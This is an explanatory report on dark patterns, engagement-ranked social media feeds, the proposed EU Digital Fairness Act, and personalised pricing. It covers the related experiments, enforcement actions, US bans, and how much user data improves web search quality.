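Sign-ups have nearly doubled, but 46% of the members who joined through the final page did so by mistake. Each change may have had an innocent reason, such as making the page tidier. The shop can count sign-ups at once, but it learns about mistakes only months later, from cancellations and complaints, and never learns about members who overlook the charge. A designer who wants to move the price back up the page will have to justify losing 800 sign-ups.

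Hanson and Kysar expected competition to favour firms that exploit consumers' biases, whether or not the firms understand those biases. Testing designs on users favours the designs that exploit biases in the same way, but within a single firm and in weeks. Albert, Sax and Helberger, who study digital consumer law, also argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement.

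Platforms tune feeds in much the same way, except that software ranks the posts separately for each user. Twitter, now called X, published its main ranking weights in 2023. In simplified form, with P standing for a predicted probability, a post's score was:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(negative feedback)

Suppose Dana has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a trail and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Leaving out reposts, the photo scores 0.12. A post insulting hikers who bring dogs has a 3% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.42 and appears first. Whoever chose the weights may have wanted more conversation. If Dana also had a 0.5% chance of asking to see less of such posts, the insult's score would fall to 0.05. A formula like this can therefore filter out posts that people complain about but still promote posts that provoke them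 into replying without complaining.

### Experiments with dark patterns

The best-known experiment on dark patterns is in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. They told 1,963 American adults that they had been signed up for identity-theft protection, which would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including an "Accept and continue (recommended)" button beside one labelled "Other options". A third group saw aggressive ones, which made people who tried to decline go through several screens of information.

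| Design | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Tripling the monthly fee made little difference. Only the aggressive version angered people. This weakens the argument that users punish companies for bad design, since a company can use the mild version to more than double its sign-ups without provoking a backlash. Nobody had to pay, though, and people may take more care with their own money.

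In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a fictitious trading website that asked people to pay immediately for a financial product. Dark patterns still affected people's decisions, but fewer people completed the purchase when they had to enter payment details. Dark patterns should therefore work best where a company already has the customer's card details and a single click completes the sale.

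The two experiments produced different results on who is most at risk. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild patterns. Zac and colleagues found that people in all groups were susceptible, with only weak evidence that income, education or age mattered. If Zac and colleagues are right, rules that protect only vulnerable groups will miss most of the people affected.

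Neither result proves that a design harmed anyone, because a clearer page can also raise sales. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues therefore measured whether a design leads people to choose against their own preferences. They first asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much data protection was worth to them. Each person then chose between two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which passed personal data to a third party. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value the person had put on data protection, so choosing the cheaper package was a mistake by their own standard. The experiment paid people for choosing consistently.

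Even with a plain design, 38% chose the wrong package. Dark patterns raised the share to 47% on average, and hiding the information about data had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points. Asking people to confirm their choice afterwards did not help. Time pressure raised the error rate on the plain design to 45%, almost as much as the average dark pattern did.

In a second experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues assigned each person a value for data protection and paid them according to the package they chose. Hiding information raised the error rate from 36% to 79%. They also tested a page with emotional wording and a coloured button. Errors rose by 18 percentage points when the page promoted the worse package and fell by 15 when it promoted the better one, a design they call a "bright pattern".

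A design can reduce mistakes overall and still hurt some people. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 customers would be better off on a new plan, but only 20 of those 70 switch when shown a plain page. Fifty people are then on the wrong plan. If the company preselects the new plan and everyone accepts it, only the 30 customers who should have stayed are on the wrong plan. This design would pass the transaction test because fewer people end up on the wrong plan, although 30 people who had made the right choice are now worse off. A regulator would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

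A 2022 study for the Commission, cited in BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. People recalled far fewer dark patterns in the industry survey that sceptics cite, perhaps because many go unnoticed or because the Commission's study counted some too mild to matter.

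### How much time online reflects poor self-control

Feeds take up people's time rather than their money, which makes mistakes harder to define. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 Americans who had Android phones. They offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the offer lasted and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after it ended, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit.

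Other participants were not paid to use less, but could set daily time limits in advance. Over 12 weeks, they used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 16%. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

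The estimate treats the plan a person makes in advance as their real preference and the later decision to keep scrolling as a lapse, but someone who planned to read for an hour and enjoyed a video instead might not consider it a lapse. The experiment also compared people with and without limits, rather than tuned and untuned apps. Messages from friends tempt people too, so design can't account for all of the 31%.

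Other experiments have tested single features or removed the whole service. In a small experiment with 76 Netflix users, researchers at the University of Chicago asked some of them to turn off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, and found that they watched less. In a far larger study before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state about 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one, a difference too small for most people to notice.

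### What feeds choose and what users say they want

In 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about posts the algorithm had chosen for them and about the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, and said these posts left them feeling worse about their political opponents.

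Across all posts, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers because people preferred posts from their own side.

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one can have mixed effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

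In a 2023 experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues. Moving users the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that they kept following accounts they had added while the algorithm was on. Turning off a feature may therefore not undo its effects.

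### Why a company might tune for its users

Companies that run these tests have good reason to make their products pleasant, because users who feel tricked can leave, and a company that measures results for long enough can see them leaving. Google researchers reported in 2015 that users who saw many poor search ads gradually learned to ignore all ads. Google then halved the number of ads in mobile searches because the long-term gain made up for the lost clicks. Facebook reported that sending fewer notifications lowered visits at first but raised use and satisfaction after about a year.

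Both results come from the companies themselves, but they show a real limit on manipulation. The boot shop's table of sign-ups makes dark patterns look successful because it covers too short a period. Counting the members who were still using the club after a year would have revealed most of the mistaken sign-ups.

Defenders of engagement-ranked feeds can also argue that what people say they want is not always a better guide than what they do. People may tell a researcher they want documentaries because it sounds respectable, then happily spend the evening watching comedies. Ranking also saves effort, since a user who follows 800 accounts can't read everything, and without ranking, the accounts that post most often will crowd out the rest. The slight overall preference for Twitter's algorithm supports this argument.

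Long-term measurement protects users only if harm eventually makes them leave. Someone who doesn't notice a $15 monthly charge keeps paying it, and someone who has formed a habit may return every day while wishing they didn't. So companies have the least reason to fix the designs that people don't notice or can't resist. The experiments suggest that tuning often helps users but sometimes works against them, and that it is hard to tell which from usage data alone.

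### Enforcement against dark patterns and addictive design

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and had made it hard to cancel. Cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would reduce Amazon's profits.

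Days before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which allowed a civil penalty, by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether the cancellation process itself was illegal.

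Issuing the refunds required a way to identify people who had not meant to join Prime. Customers who had signed up through certain pages and hardly used its benefits received money automatically. Low use is an imperfect measure of whether someone meant to join, but it comes close to the information missing from the boot shop's data.

An earlier FTC case fits Zac and colleagues' finding about single clicks. Epic Games agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over charges that players of its game Fortnite could buy things by accident, for example by pressing a button to wake the game from sleep mode. The game already had their payment details.

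The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act against addictive features. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' wellbeing. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, and in August 2024 the Commission made the withdrawal binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta on addictive design.

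A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. Neither case appears to have ended in a final decision by early December 2026. The Commission did reach a final decision on deceptive design in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as proof of identity.

American courts have also begun to consider design separately from the posts people see. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said their products had been addictive since her childhood, and awarded $6 million (张, 2026, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*). Such a verdict depends on one person's history and doesn't establish which features other companies must change.

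### Why the EU wants a regulation

The European Commission wants to set clearer rules in advance. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which applies through 27 national laws, with a regulation that applies directly. The regulation would keep the directive's general bans on misleading and aggressive practices.

The Commission says direct application is also legally required for it to enforce consumer law centrally, which it proposes to do in some cases under a companion law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could investigate widespread infringements with an EU dimension and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with €100 billion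 in worldwide turnover and €10 billion in those countries, the Commission could impose up to €6 billion, while the national maximum would have to be at least €400 million.

The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply to a free feed that keeps people scrolling without selling them anything. Breaking any of the proposal's new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice.

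### Banning deceptive interfaces

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to any business with an online interface, including online shops. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

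A regulator applying the general ban would still have to show that a design was likely to mislead or distort. Bogliacino and colleagues' test could supply that evidence, or help a company defend a bright pattern. A blacklist would ban ten designs in all circumstances, so regulators would not need such evidence for them. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) adds false claims that a product has almost sold out. A leaked draft had also covered free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

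The Commission could add to the blacklist without a new law, which partly answers the objection that companies can invent designs faster than lawmakers can ban them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. They also point to a separate ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules, which could stop a company from replacing a banned trick with a near copy.

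Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees with sceptics that existing law often bans dark patterns. She thinks the designs spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time. The blacklist would spare them that assessment, but only for the designs it covers.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 is weaker than the blacklist. It lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (rewards for returning every day) and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use. According to reports on the draft, the AI rule covers systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. In most cases, companies would have to let users turn these features off.

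Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, writes that some of the limits would protect only minors and expects that one rule could become the new cookie banner.

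The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She objects that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the consultation wanted such features on only for users who choose them. But people who answer a consultation aren't typical users, and this figure excludes those who opposed any action.

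The experiments suggest that an off switch could help, but how much would depend on its design. The limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment reduced use because people set them in advance rather than while scrolling. The Commission thought TikTok's voluntary tools were ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. A switch several menus deep, tested by the same methods as the boot shop's page, would probably change very little. If a company deliberately hid the switch, the ban on undermining the rules might apply.

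### Profiled ads and personalised prices

Article 12 would extend the Digital Services Act's two bans on ads based on profiling, which cover minors and sensitive data, from online platforms to other businesses. The ban covering minors would apply only if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Companies could still personalise prices for everyone else. Some US states have also taken up the question of personalised pricing.

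Companies would not have to process more personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This avoids forcing every website to check its visitors' ages or study their finances, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out. If a casino's software predicts that a customer will deposit money after payday and raises the size of her next offer, the casino may be exploiting a gambling problem without having labelled her as vulnerable. A regulator would have to prove that the casino knew she was.

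The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out. The ban would have addressed Calo's concern about weak moments more directly than rules about age or religion do. But it would have been hard to apply, since an ad for sleeping pills shown to someone who searches at 3 a.m. might exploit her exhaustion or help her sleep. The proposal's general rules could still cover the worst cases, but a regulator would have to argue each case individually.

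Readers of the proposal disagree about its definition of vulnerability, which includes disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The phrase "of such gravity" may exclude ordinary tiredness, although even a little time pressure increased errors in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment.

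### Reactions and next steps

BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, supported the proposal the day before its publication and called for clear red lines. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, thinks the proposal is too soft on addictive features and personalised ads. In a DSA Observatory policy brief (2026) that predates the proposal, Albert and colleagues asked for a broader rule under which exploiting a digital vulnerability would itself breach a company's duty of professional care.

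Businesses are likely to contest the costs. According to 张, the Commission's impact assessment estimates that compliance would cost companies €678 million a year, while consumers would avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. The avoided losses average about €8–9 billion a year. Including the value of people's time raises the annual benefit to €13.7 billion, so over a third of that total depends on how much of their time online people would rather have back. The compliance figure doesn't appear to include lost sales. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think tank report with input from Apple, Snapchat, Temu and TikTok among others, had called for a balanced law.

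Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the proposal, and neither had taken a position when the Commission published it. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page records that Parliament asked for legislation in December 2023, so it is likely to want strong rules on addictive design. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. If the proposal takes 22 months to be adopted, as the Digital Services Act did, companies would have to comply from about autumn 2029.

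## Who gains and who loses from personalised prices

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban personalised prices only where a company knows that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Several American states and cities have voted for wider bans. Supporters of these bans argue that buyers lose when a seller knows what each of them would pay, while Varian and other sceptics expect many buyers, especially poorer ones, to pay less. Both outcomes are possible. Many of the price changes that annoy shoppers are not personalised.

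### What counts as a personalised price

Dynamic prices, such as surge prices for taxi rides, are not personalised. They change with demand but are the same for everyone at any given moment, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). They can help buyers. According to CCIA, the economist Juan Camilo Castillo estimated in 2024 that Uber's real-time prices left riders at all income levels better off than a flat tariff would have, because they prevented very long waits.

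A student discount depends on a fact about the customer, but the shop publishes the condition and every student pays the same. Lenders use far more personal data to set higher rates for risky borrowers. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) finds this much less objectionable than pricing by willingness to pay, because the price follows the lender's costs. Companies can base a price on both. Critics accused the insurer Allstate of basing prices partly on how likely each customer was to shop around, which has nothing to do with the cost of insuring them.

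### Ten buyers and four ways to charge them

Suppose only one company sells a product, and each unit costs €0.50 to supply. Ten people each want one unit, which is worth €1 to the first, €2 to the second and so on up to €10 for the tenth. Consumer surplus is what the product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay.

| Pricing | Prices | People who buy | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
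| One price for all | €6 | 5 | €27.50 | €10 |
| Separate price for the top five | €6 for them, €3 for the rest | 8 | €35 | €13 |
| Separate price for the top two | €9 for them, €5 for the rest | 6 | €35 | €7 |
| A price for each person | €1 to €10 | 10 | €50 | €0 |

If the seller can tell only the top five from the bottom five, nobody pays more than before and three more people can afford the product. If it can pick out only the two keenest buyers, it makes the same profit, but buyers as a group are worse off because three of the original five save €1 each while the two keenest pay €3 more each.

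If a seller charges each person the most they would pay, everybody gets the product, but no buyer is better off than if it did not exist. Partial personalisation can help buyers, but whether it does depends on how the data lets the seller divide them into groups.

### Charging people for their mistakes

The example assumes that people know what the product is worth to them. Bar-Gill points out that sellers base prices on what people believe it is worth, and that people can be wrong. Someone who expects to visit a gym every week will pay more for membership than someone who knows she will go once a month, even if both end up going once a month.

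Suppose an ad leads a customer to think that a product worth €4 to him is worth €7. A seller that sets personal prices can charge him €7, so he loses €3. If the seller charged everyone €6, the customer would still buy the product and lose €2, so the personal price adds only €1 to his loss.

Personalised prices do more harm when they lead a mistaken buyer to purchase something she would not otherwise have bought. If she values a product at €2 when it is really worth €0.30 to her, the uniform €6 price keeps her from buying it. A personal price of €2 leaves her €1.70 worse off, and the seller has spent €0.50 supplying something worth €0.30 to her. Economists usually consider complete personalisation efficient because everyone who values a product above its cost gets it. Bar-Gill shows that this defence is weaker when people overestimate the value of what they are buying.

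One proposal is to cap prices separately for each customer, or to require sellers to tell each customer how much she is likely to benefit from the product. For example, a gym could use its attendance records to tell a new member how often people like her attend. Both remedies need personal data, and a regulator would have to check estimates that the seller has an incentive to inflate.

### What happened at ZipRecruiter

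The most detailed evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an American website that helps employers find staff. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a 2015 experiment with the company, which then charged small employers $99 a month. For about a month, ZipRecruiter quoted 7,867 new customers one of ten prices, chosen at random, between $19 and $399. 36% signed up at $19 and 11% at $399.

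Dubé and Misra then estimated how each employer would respond to other prices from details it gave when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered. Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue was roughly equal to profit.

| Predicted result per potential customer | Best single price | Personal prices | Personal prices capped at $499 |
|---|---|---|---|
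| Monthly price | $327 | $126 to $6,292 | $126 to $499 |
| Revenue | $39.01 | $46.57 | $42.21 |
| Consumer surplus | $95.22 | $71.41 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personal prices raised profit by 19% and cut consumer surplus by 25%. In dollars, buyers lost about three times what the company gained, so total surplus fell. Yet 63% of the employers would have paid less than the single price of $327, and smaller employers were more likely to pay less. The minority who paid more, like the two keenest buyers in the example, lost more in total than everyone else saved.

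ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499. With that cap, the company still gained 8% and buyers lost only 2%. This result suggests that much of the harm can come from a few very high prices, though Dubé and Misra do not claim that caps would work as well elsewhere.

A second experiment tested the predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter earned $37.79 per potential customer at a flat price of $249 and $41.59 with capped personalised prices, close to what the model had predicted. The difference was just short of statistically significant.

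The largest effect had little to do with personal data. ZipRecruiter learned from the random prices that it had been charging far too little, and it soon raised its price for everyone from $99 to $249. Every personalised price in the model's predictions was also above $99. Moving from $99 to the best single price raised predicted revenue by 55%, and a ban on personalised pricing would not have prevented that move.

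Limiting the data a seller may use does not reliably help buyers. Dubé and Misra recalculated personalised prices with different kinds of data left out. All the personalised schemes left buyers worse off than the seller's best single price, but some schemes that used less data were worse for buyers than the one that used all the data.

These customers were businesses that had supplied the data themselves. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports a similar split among ordinary riders in a simulation of ride-hailing prices. Personalised prices lowered consumer surplus by 2–3%, although 62.5% of riders were better off. The losers were mostly people willing to pay more for a shorter wait. The researchers blamed most of the harm to riders and drivers on the platforms' market power rather than their use of personal data, which supports Doctorow's view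 that monopoly is the bigger problem.

### Whether buyers can outwit the algorithm

People who know a seller is studying them can change their behaviour, for example by deleting cookies before they book a flight. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, tested how well people do this. They offered Americans a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5 and told them a statistical model would set the ticket's price from their survey answers. About 300 people answered questions about their attitude to risk, and another 300 rated types of film.

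Film ratings, which have no obvious link to lottery tickets, predicted what people would pay for a ticket almost as well as questions about risk did, though neither was very accurate. People asked about risk slanted their answers and lowered the model's estimate of what they would pay by 8p or 9p. People asked about films failed to lower their estimates, and their prices were about 9p higher than the risk group's.

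Before seeing the price, people could pay 10p to hide their answers and get a standard price of £1.85. Only 23% of the film group did so, compared with 31% of the risk group. Of those who left their answers visible, 76% of the film group faced the top price of £2.09 and would have saved 14p overall by hiding them, compared with 33% of the risk group. People protect themselves fairly well when they can guess how a seller uses their data, but a real seller can use thousands of details whose relevance nobody would guess.

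### How common the practice is

In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that advertised data-driven pricing tools, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to explain how those tools worked. In January 2025 its staff published initial findings that the tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets, and that the companies studied had at least 250 clients. But the staff illustrated the tools with hypothetical cases, so the findings provide little evidence of how many shops used them to charge individual prices.

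Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed publishing such early results. After he became chairman, he closed the public consultation more than two months early, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*.

Journalists and researchers have looked for personalised prices from the outside:

- **Groceries.** In one test, Instacart showed some shoppers prices up to 23% higher than others saw for the same item, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. Instacart said it had been testing prices at random. If so, these prices were not personalised, though a company can use such tests to build a model that personalises them, as ZipRecruiter did.
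- **Travel.** Bar-Gill cites an analysis by Aniko Hannak and colleagues of data from 300 people who visited 16 shopping and travel sites. It found signs of personalisation on nine of them, with some prices differing by hundreds of dollars. In 2025 a reporter changed his browser's location and found that people in San Francisco paid more than people in Phoenix for the same New York hotel rooms, as Smalley (2026) notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.
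- **Rides.** New York's City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone battery was low.
- **General retail.** Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation in which Target's app listed the same television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the phone was inside the shop. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a Californian lawsuit over location-based prices.

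Many of the companies under scrutiny deny personalising prices. Outside tests can show that two people saw different prices, but they seldom show why. Saunders thinks the practice is growing but not yet widespread among mainstream retailers. He adds that shoppers can hardly detect it because they see only their own screens.

Only the companies' own records can settle the question, and several investigators have asked for information. In May 2026 the senior Democrat on a House committee questioned 25 retailers, including Walmart and Costco (Grande, 2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026) reported that several companies it had approached own patents for tracking shoppers' behaviour, though owning a patent does not mean using it. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and workers' pay, though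 such an order is not an accusation.

### Telling buyers about personalised prices

Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure while these questions remain open. Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. EU law has required a similar notice since 2022. In the example with ten buyers, someone charged €3 and someone charged €9 would see the same notice, and neither would learn whether other people were paying more or less.

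Under the FTC's draft policy statement of August 2026, where customers reasonably expect a price that does not depend on their data, the seller should disclose both that the price is personalised and the basis for the personalisation, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement re Personalized Pricing* says that failing to make these disclosures is likely to be unfair or deceptive. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes that the draft also covers personalised discounts and coupons.

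The FTC did not propose a ban because, Ferguson said, it has no legal authority to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. Commissioners approved the draft enforcement policy statement by two votes to none and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. A final statement would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and the agency would still have to prove each case.

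Fuller disclosure might have warned the film group that their ratings mattered, but Bó and colleagues cite another experiment in which explaining an algorithm made people worse at choosing what to hide from it. Disclosure works best when people can switch to another seller. A rider who learns that an app has personalised her fare can check a rival app, if there is one. Disclosure does not help Bar-Gill's gym member, who can understand exactly how the gym set her price and still overestimate how often she will go.

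### Banning them

By early December 2026, three states and Seattle had enacted bans, and two more bills were waiting for a signature.

| Place | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Enacted in 2026 | Groceries |
| Connecticut | Enacted in 2026 | Personalised pricing |
| New Jersey | Signed on 23 July 2026 | Groceries; shoppers can sue |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Personalised pricing |
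| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November 2026; awaiting the mayor | Online and in shops, with exemptions |
| New York State | Legislature passed it on 5 June 2026; awaiting the governor | Online and in shops, with exemptions |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned for New York City's bill, names the four enacted bans in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls New Jersey's law one of the strongest in the country.

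New York City's council approved its bill by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting his signature on 4 December. It will become law without his signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days of receiving it. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the state bill, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). Smalley reports that advocates fear she will weaken it even if she signs.

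A grocery workers' union supported a proposed ban on electronic shelf labels, but state legislators dropped it. These labels normally show everyone in the aisle the same price, so they are better suited to dynamic pricing, but they can also be used for personalised pricing. Bar-Gill mentions that the British chain B&Q tested labels that connected to customers' phones and adjusted the price using their loyalty-card data and spending habits.

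### When a discount is a personal price

A ban has to deal with discounts, because a seller can turn any set of personal prices into a list price with personal discounts. In the example, a list price of €10 with discounts of up to €9 has the same effect as charging each person the most they would pay. Exempting every discount would make the ban meaningless. EPIC (2026) therefore asked the city to include discounts in its definition. Assemblymember Torres, a sponsor of the state bill, said companies may offer legitimate discounts but may not "find your max price, then throw a 'discount' on it", according to WAMC's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

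The state bill would allow discounts for groups such as pensioners and veterans, as well as traditional loyalty schemes. According to Loeb & Loeb, a law firm, the seller must disclose who qualifies, offer the discount to everyone who does, and not use personal data to change the price before the discount. The city's bill also exempts transparent discounts and rewards.

These conditions preserve some of the personalisation that helps buyers. If the bottom five people in the example are all students, the seller can advertise a €3 student price and consumer surplus stays at €13. But if only their browsing history distinguishes them, the seller must return to a single price of €6, and three of them no longer buy.

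Business groups object to losing discounts of that kind. The Business Council of New York State (2026) argued that an earlier version of the state bill would have banned, for example, a 10% discount offered to a shopper who had left a coat in an online basket. NetChoice (2026) made a similar complaint about the city's bill. CCIA argues that personalised pricing in practice mostly means discounts for price-sensitive shoppers, many of whom have low incomes.

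Whether shoppers lose when such offers end depends on the new list price. If the boot shop could no longer give hesitant visitors 15% off, it might charge everyone $160, which hurts those visitors, or $136, which helps Dana. ZipRecruiter's results suggest that buyers as a group can gain from a single price even when most of them pay more, but those results don't show what a boot shop would do.

A supermarket needs purchase records to run a loyalty scheme, but the same records can help it work out what each customer would pay. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which would enforce the city's ban, wanted companies to use data from discount schemes only to run those schemes. The Partnership for New York City warned in its *Partnership testimony on surveillance pricing* (2026) that businesses facing different city and state rules would probably drop all their data-based offers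 to New Yorkers.

The department can fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. If a shop makes an extra $10 from each personalised price, the maximum fine makes the practice unprofitable once the city catches more than one case in 100. Catching that many may be difficult, because shoppers rarely see what other people pay. The department and EPIC asked the council to let shoppers sue too. A lobbyist for New York's technology companies warned that businesses might abandon loyalty schemes to avoid lawsuits. Even if shoppers could sue, they would need the company's records to prove that a price was personalised.

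## Whether more data keeps rivals out

Personalised prices do most harm where buyers have no other seller to buy from, so it matters whether a company's data keeps competitors out. It can do so only if extra data improves the service and customers respond to the improvement. Researchers have measured both effects in web search.

### How much data improves search results

For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz answered the same searches with the same algorithm but used different shares of its records of past clicks, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated a sample of the results, alongside Google's and Bing's, without knowing which engine had produced them.

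| Search phrases, by popularity | Average searches a week | Share of traffic | Does more data help Cliqz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Hardly, beyond a fifth of its data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Hardly, beyond a fifth of its data |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Hardly, beyond a fifth of its data |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes, even at 100% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes, even at 100% |

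Raters found Cliqz about as good as Google on popular searches but much worse on rare ones. Rare searches made up 74% of the traffic, but that figure is for a small company. A phrase that appeared once in Cliqz's week of records may reach Google thousands of times. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.7% of Bing searches over a year were for phrases that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

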